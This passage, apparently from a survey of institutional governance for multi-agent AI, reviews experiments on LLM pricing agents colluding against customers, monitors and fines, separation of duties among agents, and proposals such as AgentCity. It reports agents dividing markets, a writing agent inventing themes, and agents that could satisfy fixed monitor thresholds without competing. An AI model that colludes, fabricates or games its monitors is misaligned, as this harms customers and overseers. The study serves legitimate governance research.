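The researchers also compare each population with an artificial reference player, which ranks outcomes first by its own survival and then by its remaining wealth. When the game has several equilibria (outcomes where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice), the player follows the one with the most survivors and, if several tie, avoids exploiting anyone. At each decision, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying a random amount instead. The "institutional alignment gap" is the share of agents lost among language models minus the share lost among reference players.

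For Gemini 3 Pro, adding back the gap shows how the reference player must have done.

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro eliminated | Gap in points | Implied loss of reference players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | −63 | 79% |
| Progressive | 9% | −16 | 26% |
| Vote | 18% | −7 | 25% |
| All-or-nothing | 41% | −6 | 47% |
| Regressive | 48% | +44 | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 41 per cent of its agents under all-or-nothing, but its negative gap makes it look safer than the reference player. Its large advantage under random elimination mostly reflects how badly the reference player did. The regressive rule and all-or-nothing differ by 50 points on this measure, but by only 7 in actual losses. The raw outcomes are better evidence for choosing a rule because they don't depend on what the researchers decided an ideal player should want. "Alignment" is also a misleading name for the measure, because it doesn't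 take any principal's wishes into account.

The researchers recommend testing rules before real deployment with the actual models, resources and threshold. The deployer would reject any rule that exceeds preset limits on collapse and exploitation, and repeat the trials whenever the model, prompt or rule changes. This is sensible because the same voting rule is nearly harmless with one model and the deadliest with another. But someone who knows how a model reacts could also choose a rule that ruins a particular member without giving any agent a harmful instruction.

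### Elimination and pluralism

In IABench-CA, elimination represents consequences such as throttling or shutdown. Eliminating an agent reduces pluralism among principals only if the agents serve different principals. The benchmark's agents have no principals, and each group runs on one model, so it measures the loss of agents but not any loss of pluralism.

An agent can also lose its place in the group without losing any control over the outcome, because it had none. In the example with 1, 5 and 6 units, B and C together can reach the threshold of 10 without A, but neither can reach it with A alone. By the Shapley-Shubik index, B and C each have half of the power to reach it, and A has none. Removing A lowers the effective number of agents, measured by wealth, from 2.3 to 2.0, while removing B lowers it to 1.3 and removing C lowers it to 1.4. A designer who looked only at concentration would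 therefore consider sacrificing the poorest agent the mildest option.

But A may have interests that B and C don't share, and it might have influenced a later decision with a different threshold. If a rule keeps removing the smallest member, each loss can look minor while the number of parties shrinks. The researchers therefore want operators to get an alert when the same kind of agent keeps being eliminated.

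## Enforced rules and written prohibitions in a simulated market

In the games about losses, agents harmed other members of their own group. Sellers can instead profit together at the expense of their customers, who have no agent in the game. If two firms each stop selling the product that the other makes more cheaply, customers have only one supplier for each product, even though the market still has two firms.

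The strongest experimental evidence that enforced rules can prevent collusion comes from *Institutional AI*, in which Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared enforced rules with a written prohibition in the agents' prompts. With neither, half of 90 simulated markets ended in what they call severe collusion. The share was 44.4 per cent with the prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforced rules.

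### Competing by quantity

The study uses Cournot competition, a model that the economist Cournot published in 1838. Firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. In this study, each good sells at

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the combined output of all firms.

Suppose a unit costs 40 to make. A single firm maximizes its profit by making 60 units, which sell at 70 each and earn it 1,800. Two competing firms make 40 units each, the price falls to 60, and they earn 800 each, or 1,600 together. Neither can gain by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium, which serves as the benchmark for competition. If each made only 30 units, they would earn 900 each, but either could then raise its output to 45 and earn about 1,013.

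With two goods, firms can also avoid competing by specialising. In the study, the first firm can make good A for 40 and good B for 50, and the second firm has these costs reversed. The table shows the formula's results for one round.

| | Competition | Complete division |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper good | 46.7 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of the other good | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
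| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each good | 0.54 | 1 |
| Effective number of sellers of each good | 1.9 | 1 |

Under complete division, each firm could still make an extra 200 in a single round by producing 20 units of the other's good. It has a reason to hold back only if it expects the other firm to retaliate in later rounds.

### Collusion without an agreement

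Economists studied this problem before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested programs that use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The programs could not communicate, but they came to charge more than competing firms would. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Some economists doubt that all such results reflect coordination, because programs that try too few prices can also end up with high ones.

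Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, and prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Prices rose further when the prompt repeated that profit was important than when it mentioned that lower prices sell more. Agents also set higher prices after the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into the agents' notes, so this concern probably contributed to the high prices. A later version of the paper reports similar results for GPT-5.2.

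*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the market with two firms and two goods. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the goods completely, and consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73 per cent of its competitive level. Of the six models tested, many divided the goods, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers.

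Lin and colleagues never told the agents to collude, but their prompt suggested that making very little of a product, or none, may be justified if it is expensive to make. When each firm has one expensive product, this is a fairly strong hint to divide the market.

Competition law has trouble with such cases because it generally requires an agreement between the firms, and these agents never exchanged a message. A rule that depends only on what happens in the market would avoid that problem.

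### Three versions of the market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same market, with a prompt that doesn't include this hint. Each firm's agent saw up to 30 past rounds and its own notes. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs of firms ran on a single model and three mixed two models, and each of the six pairs played 15 runs under each condition:

- With no governance, the agents only had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
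- With the written prohibition, the prompt also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warned that decisions might be monitored, but violations had no consequences.
- With enforced rules, a program monitored the market and another could fine or suspend firms. Every round, each firm received a notice of its standing and how to improve it.

The researchers call the second condition "constitutional", but they warn readers not to confuse it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models.

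*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, explains the reasoning behind the third condition. It argues that training cannot guarantee good behaviour because models may learn goals their developers did not intend, models may override safety principles that get in the way of a goal, and agents that behave well alone may drift into collusion together. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to complement training by designing environments in which following the rules is each agent's best choice.

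The rules are written as a governance graph, with five possible states for a firm (active, warned, fined, credited and suspended) and arrows for the permitted moves between them. A public file sets out the graph, the conditions for each move and the size of the fines, and does not change during a run.

The monitor, called the Oracle, is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in step, firms whose outputs stay very similar, concentrated markets and specialised firms. The enforcer, called the Controller, can make only the moves that the graph allows. It records each move in a log whose earlier entries nobody can change.

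### From evidence to a fine and back

Suppose two firms have divided the goods between them. The monitor detects the high concentration and opens a case under the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. The enforcer checks that the graph allows a move from active to warned, then makes the move. The firm's next prompt includes the status "under review", a warning that penalties may follow, and advice to diversify.

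If the division continues, the firm pays a fine of 35 per cent of a round's profit. Later fines rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, and the minimum fine is $200. A firm that keeps coordinating can be suspended, which forces its production to zero for a fixed number of rounds.

The graph also specifies how sanctions are lifted or reduced. A warning expires after some time. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of more balanced production, which it can use to lower its fine by one step. A fined firm gets no relief while the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.65.

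The paper includes three sample notices, each from a different run. In one, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20 in total, and its latest fine was $1,442 at the 100 per cent rate. The total matches three fines on a profit of $1,442, at 35, 75 and 100 per cent. The firm paid its latest fine in round 11 but was still on the penalty list in round 25, with no clean rounds recorded. In another run, a Gemini firm had regained its good standing by round 23.

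Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the aim as a condition for deterrence,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the worked example, complete division earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35 per cent on a profit of 1,800 costs 630, so division stops paying if the chance of a fine in each round is above about 56 per cent. At the 100 per cent rate, a chance of about 20 per cent is enough.

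### The effect of enforcement

The researchers sort runs into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceed their competitive levels. The last two rows of the table convert the paper's averages into a more familiar form, using the competitive values from the worked example.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules | Competitive level |
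|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Main good's share of output in the more specialised firm | 82% | 81% | 67% | 64% |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier for all six pairs of firms. A test that treats each pair as one observation gave a reported p-value of 0.031, the smallest possible with six pairs. This is strong evidence that the enforced rules changed what the firms produced.

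The enforcer took action in 81 of the 90 runs, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Firms earned only 30 credits.

The prohibition had a small effect on average, but larger and opposite effects on some models. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. With only 15 runs each, part of this could be chance. Across the six pairs, mean tiers differed by up to 1.20 with the prohibition, 0.80 without governance and 0.54 with enforcement. So enforcement seems to have made the outcome depend less on the choice of model, which is one of the main things a structural safeguard should do.

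### Specialisation is not the same as high prices

The tiers measure how firms divide production, but customers care about prices, and a division that counts as collusion can still produce low prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in earlier runs by Lin and colleagues often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite goods, the total for each good is 85 units and the price is 57.5, lower than the competitive price of 63.3. This would still count as severe collusion under the tiers, because more than about 84 per cent of each firm's output is a single good.

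The study reports no prices or consumer surplus, and its profit figures are hard to interpret. It reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for ungoverned firms, although even dividing the market completely would raise their profits by only about 25 per cent. The figure would make sense if it were profit from the whole run divided by the competitive profit for a single round.

Total profit without governance averaged $79,829 per run. One sample notice is from round 25, so if all runs were equally long, each lasted at least 25 rounds and the two firms together earned at most about $3,190 per round, no more than 11 per cent above the competitive level of $2,889. If the runs lasted at least 28 rounds, the firms earned less than the competitive level. The GPT-5 Mini firm that received the highest fine had apparently been earning $1,442 per round, almost exactly the competitive profit of $1,444 per firm.

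It is therefore uncertain how much the severe collusion harmed customers, or how much the enforced rules helped them. The rules clearly reduced the dominance of one firm in each market. This matters for pluralism even when prices are low, because a customer with two real suppliers can switch if one later raises its price.

The monitor also tracks the two measures that define the tiers, and the notices advised firms to diversify, so an agent could do well on the test simply by following that advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing more. Testing for this would require a measure that the monitor doesn't use, such as prices.

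### Fines, feedback and wording

Unlike the written prohibition, the enforced rules came with regular feedback and specific advice for each agent, as well as fines. A condition with the same feedback and advice but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

The researchers also put more work into the enforced rules than into the prohibition. They tried several versions of the rules, kept one that reduced severe collusion and then, as is good practice, collected new runs for the final comparison. The paper doesn't describe a similar search for the most effective prohibition.

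The closest independent test is Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices rather than quantities, and Garra measured their average price on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With the prompt that had produced higher prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the results were:

| Intervention | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
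|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty. They only saw their profits fall when prices stayed high, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. This supports the view that changing payoffs can work without notices or advice. But the warning also seems to have helped, and seven runs per condition with one model are too few for a precise comparison.

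*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from a prompt. Two GPT-5-mini agents with long-term goals charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. After a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 29 per cent below it, close to the cost of production. There were only five runs per condition, but the change is too large to dismiss. In the Cournot market, the written prohibition seemed to make collusion worse with the same model.

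The difference may lie in what the agents had to do to comply. A seller that wants to avoid colluding on price can charge less. In the Cournot market, each firm can make one good more cheaply than the other, so even a competing firm makes more of that good. The prohibition bans specialising in a way that leaves products to competitors, but it also includes an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit. An agent cannot easily tell sensible specialisation from market division.

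These experiments show that written prohibitions are unreliable, not that they never work. Keppo and colleagues point to a problem that remains even if a prohibition is effective. The firm that writes the agent's prompt also profits from high prices, so it may have little reason to include the prohibition, and a regulator may be unable to check whether it did.

### Enforcement compared with trained values

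None of the three conditions changed the models' training, so the experiment compares two ways of governing the same models. It doesn't show whether enforcement works better than training agents to compete fairly. In every condition, the agents' goal was to maximise profit, and the fines changed which choices were profitable. Even a purely selfish agent should respond to such fines, so they are useful when nobody can verify an agent's values.

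A later paper, *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026), goes further, arguing that AI governance must rely exclusively on formal sanctions because we cannot assume that agents have internalised good values. The experiment does not support relying on sanctions alone. Doubts about trained values are a reason to add sanctions, but they don't show that training is useless.

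There is evidence that the choice of model can greatly affect pricing. Lee placed four firms in a pricing market with no rules against collusion and ran each combination of models 20 times. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. These differences come from the models, though they don't show that any developer succeeded in training a model to compete.

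Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the record of warnings, fines and recoveries to train future agents. They haven't tested this, and the training could teach agents either to compete or to stay just below the monitor's thresholds.

### More sellers and established collusion

Two firms can coordinate more easily than many, so the study may exaggerate how often collusion would occur without governance. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments with a DeepSeek model, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But Lee's Claude and Gemini agents colluded even with four sellers.

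Using different models does not reliably reduce collusion either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar tiers in mixed and single-model pairs, which Lee describes as consistent with his own results. Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

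Lee's mixed markets also show that the agent with the most influence on prices may not earn the most profit. Gemini started with the highest prices and tended to keep prices up across the market, but DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and took a larger share of the profit. A regulator that looks for the most profitable firm could therefore miss the one that led prices up.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to test their rules with three or more firms, open communication and more models. They also left contracts, private information and the entry of new firms out of their market. The last omission may matter, because in Garra's experiment a third seller that set random prices near the competitive level lowered prices more than the hidden penalty did.

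The enforced rules were also in place from the first round, and the first sanction took effect around round five on average. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that this and similar experiments intervene while collusion is forming. They don't show whether the same fines could break up a division that both firms have profited from for a long time.

The study also assumes that the monitor sees every firm's true output and that the enforcer is honest. Monitoring was easy because the simulation recorded all quantities. A dishonest enforcer could use its power to fine and suspend firms to favour one of them, so trusting the rules requires trusting whoever controls the enforcer.

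## Dividing authority among agents

An enforcer that can fine and suspend others needs limits on its own power. Human organisations often create such limits by dividing authority, and designers of multi-agent systems have begun to copy two of their methods.

Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. In a bank, for instance, one employee prepares a payment and another has to approve it. Separation of powers means that different bodies make the rules, carry them out and judge violations. A bank can separate duties without separating powers. If one manager writes the payment rules, appoints both employees and hears all complaints, neither employee can make a payment alone, but the manager controls the whole procedure.

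### How many must act together

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a system really separates duties. The method is to list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file or reading stored passwords, and look for the smallest groups of participants (people or agents) that can bring about each one. The paper calls all participants "principals", even agents that act for somebody else.

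In one example, a case handler at a bank wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, the system cannot pay. If the handler can pay directly, the system has more authority, and one participant holds it. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the system has the same authority, but two participants must act together to use it.

Suppose a system can bring about k of the n outcomes on the list, and outcome i requires at least mᵢ participants. Then

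total authority = k / n,

separation = (Σᵢ mᵢ) / k,

where the sum covers only the k outcomes that the system can bring about. A separation of 1 means that a single participant is always enough.

Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations of three coding tools against a list of 599 outcomes. The table compares two settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| | Ask for approval | Full Access |
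|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the system can bring about | 597 | 599 |
| Total authority | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Outcomes that require both the assistant and the user | 279 | 0 |
| Outcomes the assistant can bring about alone | 318 (53%) | 599 (100%) |
| Separation | 1.467 | 1.000 |

With approval, 318 outcomes require one participant and 279 require two, so the separation is (318 + 558) / 597, or 1.467. Full Access adds only two outcomes to what the system can do, and its main effect is to remove the user from 279 decisions.

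Adding agents does not necessarily divide authority. A Codex assistant can start further assistants with the same permissions, which Chen and colleagues call replication. Each copy can do alone whatever the first assistant could, so a thousand copies would leave the separation at 1.467. Adding a reviewer whose approval is necessary does raise the separation. In Google's Gemini CLI, a model that reviews actions raised it from 1.857 to 2.837 in the default mode without changing total authority.

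A reviewer may also have powers of its own. In another Codex mode, a model called the Guardian, rather than the user, reviews requests. The average separation is again 1.467, but the Guardian can bring about 134 of the outcomes alone, while the user in the approval mode cannot bring about any alone. The Guardian mode therefore has an additional independent holder of authority, which the average doesn't measure.

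The measure has other limits. It gives every outcome the same weight, however harmful, and covers what participants could do rather than what they usually do. It also counts every reviewer as separate, even a careless one, and Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission requests. Finally, it treats the settings as fixed, so neither column of the table includes the important power of a user who can switch Codex between the two modes.

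### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) presents a system that writes documents from a set of sources. The system is built around separation of duties, with seven agents that each have their own task and access to information.

| Agent | Task | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Turns the user's request into a specification | None of the documents |
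| Commutator | Decides which agents should work on a project | Conversations from earlier projects |
| Curator | Organises and labels documents | Conversations from earlier projects |
| Composer | Writes drafts from the sources | Documents reserved for the Critic |
| Corroborator | Checks claims against the sources | Documents reserved for the Critic |
| Critic | Judges the argument and whether the draft meets the specification | The sources |
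| Compressor | Shortens long message histories | Everything except the history it receives |

Only the Concierge may ask the user questions. The most important restriction is that the Critic cannot open the sources. A reviewer who has read them may overlook a gap in the argument because they know that the evidence exists. The Critic has to judge the draft as a reader would. The program gives the Critic no function for opening the sources, so no instruction can change this restriction.

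The Composer's draft first goes to the Corroborator, which rejects it if any claim lacks support. If the draft passes, the Critic scores it from 0 to 100. A draft that scores below 85 goes back to the Composer with comments. An accepted document therefore requires at least three agents, and the Corroborator and the Critic can block drafts but not write them.

Waites ran 474 small projects, of which 69 per cent finished successfully at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and rejected 52 per cent. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points, or 79 per cent, between the first and last drafts. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

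These figures show that the system works as a procedure, but they are weak evidence that it produces reliable documents. The system keeps revising a draft until its score reaches 85, so the last score would usually be higher than the first even if the scores were partly random. The Critic also provides the only measure of quality. A coin toss would produce the same nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, so the split is weak evidence for Waites's view that the Corroborator discriminates between them. Individual cases are better evidence. The Corroborator rejected six consecutive drafts about the system's own memory, one of them because the Composer had presented a single event as routine behaviour.

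In another case, the task was impossible because the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research using only the titles and snippets in a list of search results. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. It then pointed out the problem and asked for clarification, but the Corroborator rejected that too. Its third draft was an accurate bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. In its fourth, the Composer openly refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and this draft scored 85.

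Waites argues that the division of roles made honesty the best strategy, although nobody had told the Composer to refuse. This is plausible, but the Composer had access to texts about institutional design, which may have suggested the refusal. Waites mentions a similar earlier case in which no such texts were available. The rejection of the second attempt also shows that the procedure did not reward honesty at every step.

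The study didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a Critic that could read the sources, so it can't show how much the division of duties contributed. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under close human direction. Waites divided duties among the agents but kept the final authority. He chose the tasks, corrected errors and settled disputes.

### A constitution for agents with different owners

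That arrangement is harder to copy when agents belong to different people and no owner can give orders to all of them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a separation of powers for this case. Agents would write rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared public record that no single party can easily alter.

| Branch | Who acts | Powers | Limits |
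|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Agents | Propose and vote on rules for particular tasks | Cannot carry out the rules or change the constitution |
| Execution | Software | Carries out tasks under those rules | Cannot change the rules |
| Adjudication | Humans | Freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution | Cannot start tasks or propose rules for them |

A proposal requires at least five sponsors. After up to three rounds of discussion, the agents rank all the proposals. The system compares the proposals in pairs and chooses the one that wins the most comparisons, provided that 60 per cent of agents have taken part. A program then checks that the winner respects the constitution. Once the rule is in force, agents bid for the work, and the system weighs their reputation and skills against their price.

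The branches also see different information. Legislators see how well tasks went but not the inner workings of the software. The executing side sees the terms of a contract but not the debate behind it. Judges see the voting record and a log of what happened.

Humans write the constitution and the procedures of all three branches, and the agents cannot change them. Each agent's owner pays a deposit, which the judges can reduce if the agent breaks the rules. Ruan and Zhang expect this to give owners a reason to make sure their agents follow the rules. They argue that if most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will behave acceptably.

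One rule directly limits concentration by using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to stop any producer from winning more than about 63 per cent of the tasks. This limit is weak because, by the formula, the effective number of producers could fall to about 2.5 even if a thousand took part.

The voting rule could also let a few owners dominate. Each agent has one vote, so an owner with a hundred agents has a hundred votes. The deposits make this expensive, but a rich owner could still afford it. The system flags agents that rank proposals suspiciously alike, but agents that run on the same model might rank them alike without coordinating.

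All of this remains a proposal. Ruan and Zhang describe an experiment with 200 agents and ten runs of each of four versions of the system, and further tests with up to 1,000 agents, but they report no results from these. They had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible.

The experiment will use a program as the judge instead of a person, so even the finished results would provide little evidence about human judges. The last of the four versions adds this simulated judge, financial incentives and outside funders together. If that version does best, it will be unclear which addition helped.

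### Who controls the enforcer

Dividing authority moves some control to whoever designs the division. In AgentCity, four "clerk" agents register members, lead debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. They can't vote, but they could influence what others vote on. Ruan and Zhang assume the clerks are trustworthy and leave the problem of untrustworthy clerks to later work.

The human judges have even more control. They can punish agents, freeze their work and amend the constitution. Because the same body judges violations and changes the highest rules, the design departs from a strict separation of powers. Limits on the panel include a quorum of at least five and a ban on judging cases that involve one's own agents. A two-thirds majority of judges can also penalise a colleague. Still, Ruan and Zhang concede that the design has no defence if the judges are corrupt and most agents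 are hostile.

Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rules, used in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), helps locate this control. Operational rules govern daily work, collective-choice rules govern how a group makes decisions, and constitutional rules govern who has authority. AgentCity's agents control only the operational rules. Someone who wanted lasting power over the system would try to control the constitutional rules.

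What an enforcer allows also depends on the records it uses. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a test of two programs meant to block forbidden transfers of confidential files. With a permission record that could change during ordinary work, 22 of 384 runs ended in a violation. With a fixed record of the original permission, none did. So whoever keeps the permission record has considerable control over what the enforcer allows, even without any power to punish.

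On a commercial platform, one company may write the rules, run the enforcer and keep the records. The operator of the AITRAP contest, for instance, could change taxes and rewards while the agents were competing. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the widespread tolerance of centralised rule with little accountability in online communities.

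In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that when agents of different people routinely deal with each other, a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody will be able to settle disputes between the platforms. Each platform would be a sovereign over its own agents, whereas the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought the cure for disorder was a single sovereign over everyone.

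If each platform governed its own agents, authority would be divided, but an individual user might still have little choice. Suppose Ana's agent on one platform buys a service from Ben's agent on another, and the service never arrives. Each platform can punish its own agents, but neither can make the other pay. Ana also cannot easily leave her platform if most of her customers use it.

Consent to each deal doesn't solve the problem. Baronchelli uses Hobbes's idea that a person who authorises a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. Ana can authorise her agent to accept a price, but nobody has authorised the standard terms that emerge from thousands of such deals and limit what her agent can get.

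### Several institutions, records, appeals and judges

Baronchelli proposes instead that different institutions hold different powers, as they do in markets. On a stock market, for example, an exchange runs the trading, a clearing house settles the trades, a regulator investigates abuse and courts hear disputes. A company that controls the exchange cannot decide a lawsuit against itself. The same division could apply to agents if the platform wrote the trading rules but an outside body kept the records and imposed fines. This would work only if the platform could not dismiss that body or cut off its access to data.

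Public records make abuse easier to discover. In AgentCity, anyone could read the contracts and see which services carry out which tasks, though not what happens inside each service. But evidence of unfair treatment doesn't help Ana unless somebody can act on it. Baronchelli therefore asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

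An appeal is particularly important when code enforces a rule. Someone who breaks an ordinary law can argue in court that the law was unfair or did not apply. If software makes the forbidden act impossible, no violation comes before a judge, so the people affected need another way to challenge the rule. Törnberg recommends that decision-makers record their reasons and that independent bodies hear appeals, but warns that an appeal may only repeat the original bias if those bodies are not truly independent.

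Human judges can weigh circumstances that the rules did not anticipate, and others can hold them responsible. Their main weakness is that they are slow. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) point out in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that machines make decisions far faster than people can oversee them. AgentCity addresses this by letting software freeze suspicious work until the judges decide. This seems sensible for acts that are hard to reverse, but it gives software the first decision. If the judges are overloaded, a temporary freeze could ruin a business before anyone reviews it.

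These replies are fairly convincing as a description of what good governance requires but less convincing as a prediction, because a platform that benefits from its control may refuse to share it. *The Networked Leviathan* (2023) argues that company leaders will have to give up some control over platforms and that this would serve their own profit interests. That may be true where distrust drives users away, but regulators would probably have to require companies to share control where users have nowhere else to go.

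### Branches that are separate only in name

Agents with separate roles may still serve the same interests. If one company owns the agents that write, apply and judge the rules, it can rewrite or replace any agent that decides against it. The division may still catch mistakes, as Waites hopes, but it doesn't limit the company. A practical test is to ask who can change or dismiss each agent. If the same person can do this to all of them, the system has one principal.

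AgentCity has a related weakness even with many owners. Its legislative and executive functions are distinct, but the same agents vote on a task's budget and deadline and then compete for the work, so they may profit from the terms they set.

Branches can also share a model and therefore its errors. Suppose a worker makes a certain kind of mistake in 10 per cent of cases, and a reviewer would make the same mistake in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 per cent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

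0.01 + 0.09ρ.

If the two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an error gets past the reviewer in 5.5 per cent of cases. At a correlation of 1, this rises to 10 per cent, and the reviewer catches nothing. By Chen and colleagues' measure, there would be two participants in every case. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge the same problem for AgentCity, where the agents that repeat a valuable task to check the result may all run on one model.

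Giving agents different information can make up for some of this. All the agents in Waites's system ran on Claude 4.5 models, but the sources could not mislead the Critic because it never saw them. It could still share the Composer's idea of a good argument. Designers therefore need different models or different information to guard against shared errors. Two models owned by one company provide this protection, but guarding against shared interests requires different owners.

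### Bounded agents

Dividing authority is easier if no agent can do everything. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should combine deliberately limited agents instead of making single agents ever more capable and general. Developers can limit an agent's knowledge, tools, computing power or permitted actions. For example, no agent in a company should be able to read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders all at once.

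Hyland and colleagues argue that a single general system tends to combine abilities, authority, data and tools in one place. Anyone who captures it gets all of them, and one change of policy affects everyone who depends on it. If these powers are divided among agents with narrow mandates, preferably with different owners, control becomes easier to share and contest. Different groups could also have agents that represent their interests.

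Hyland and colleagues point out that somebody has to coordinate the limited agents, and that a coordinator with access to everything would restore the concentration that the design should prevent. They suggest limiting the coordinator too, publishing the rules by which it assigns tasks, and having several coordinators check each other. Limiting the coordinator resembles the cap in the resource game, which helped because it applied to the most powerful agent. But every check takes time and computing power, and they accept that some tasks, such as open-ended research, may still need more general agents.

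The July 2026 incident also suggests that limits on each agent do not necessarily limit the group, since the OpenAI agents achieved more together than any one of them probably could have alone. Hyland and colleagues recognise that groups can behave in unexpected ways, but reply that people can monitor messages between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a large model. That advantage depends on the agents communicating only through channels that the monitors can see.

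The position paper offers no experiment comparing the two approaches. Its argument for limiting agents is stronger than its argument that this spreads power among people. Most of the benefit for pluralism would come from having different owners, which the proposal allows but does not require.

### Principles for institutions

Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions made up of agents, drawing on research into human organisations. He illustrates them with scientific journals in which agents write and review papers:

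- Reciprocity: those who benefit from a shared institution contribute to it, for instance by reviewing papers before they can submit their own.
- Accountable authority: editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
- Separate functions: the journal judges whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves.
- Independent perspectives: reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their opinions before seeing those of others.
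- Criticism and correction: published findings stay open to challenge, and the journal rewards people or agents that test them.
- Human direction: people decide on goals and acceptable risks, while agents have some freedom in how they pursue them.
- Adaptation: the institution learns from its results and revises its rules.

The principle of independent perspectives addresses both shared ownership and shared models, so it is stricter than a rule that only requires two reviewers. Other principles can conflict with each other. Törnberg suggests giving editorial authority to agents that have performed well, but warns that this may concentrate power among established reviewers. Requiring reviews before submission could also keep out small operators that can't afford them.

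Törnberg presents the seven principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them on matched groups of agents that differ only in their rules. He describes MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, which implements five of the principles. Evidence from human institutions may not apply to agents, because an owner can copy or replace an agent, so a bad reputation may matter little. He therefore wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

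Törnberg argues that the humans who direct a system must be accountable to the people it affects. AgentCity only partly meets this condition. Its funders set the goals and its agent owners have votes through their agents, but customers without an agent have no vote on the rules that determine what the agents produce.

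## Whether rules can work without cooperative agents

An institution's rules can only deal with what people can describe in advance and check afterwards, however well it divides authority. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this leaves a loss that rules can't remove if agents care only about their own payoffs. They conclude that developers must build prosocial agents, which also give weight to others' welfare.

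### What a contract leaves out

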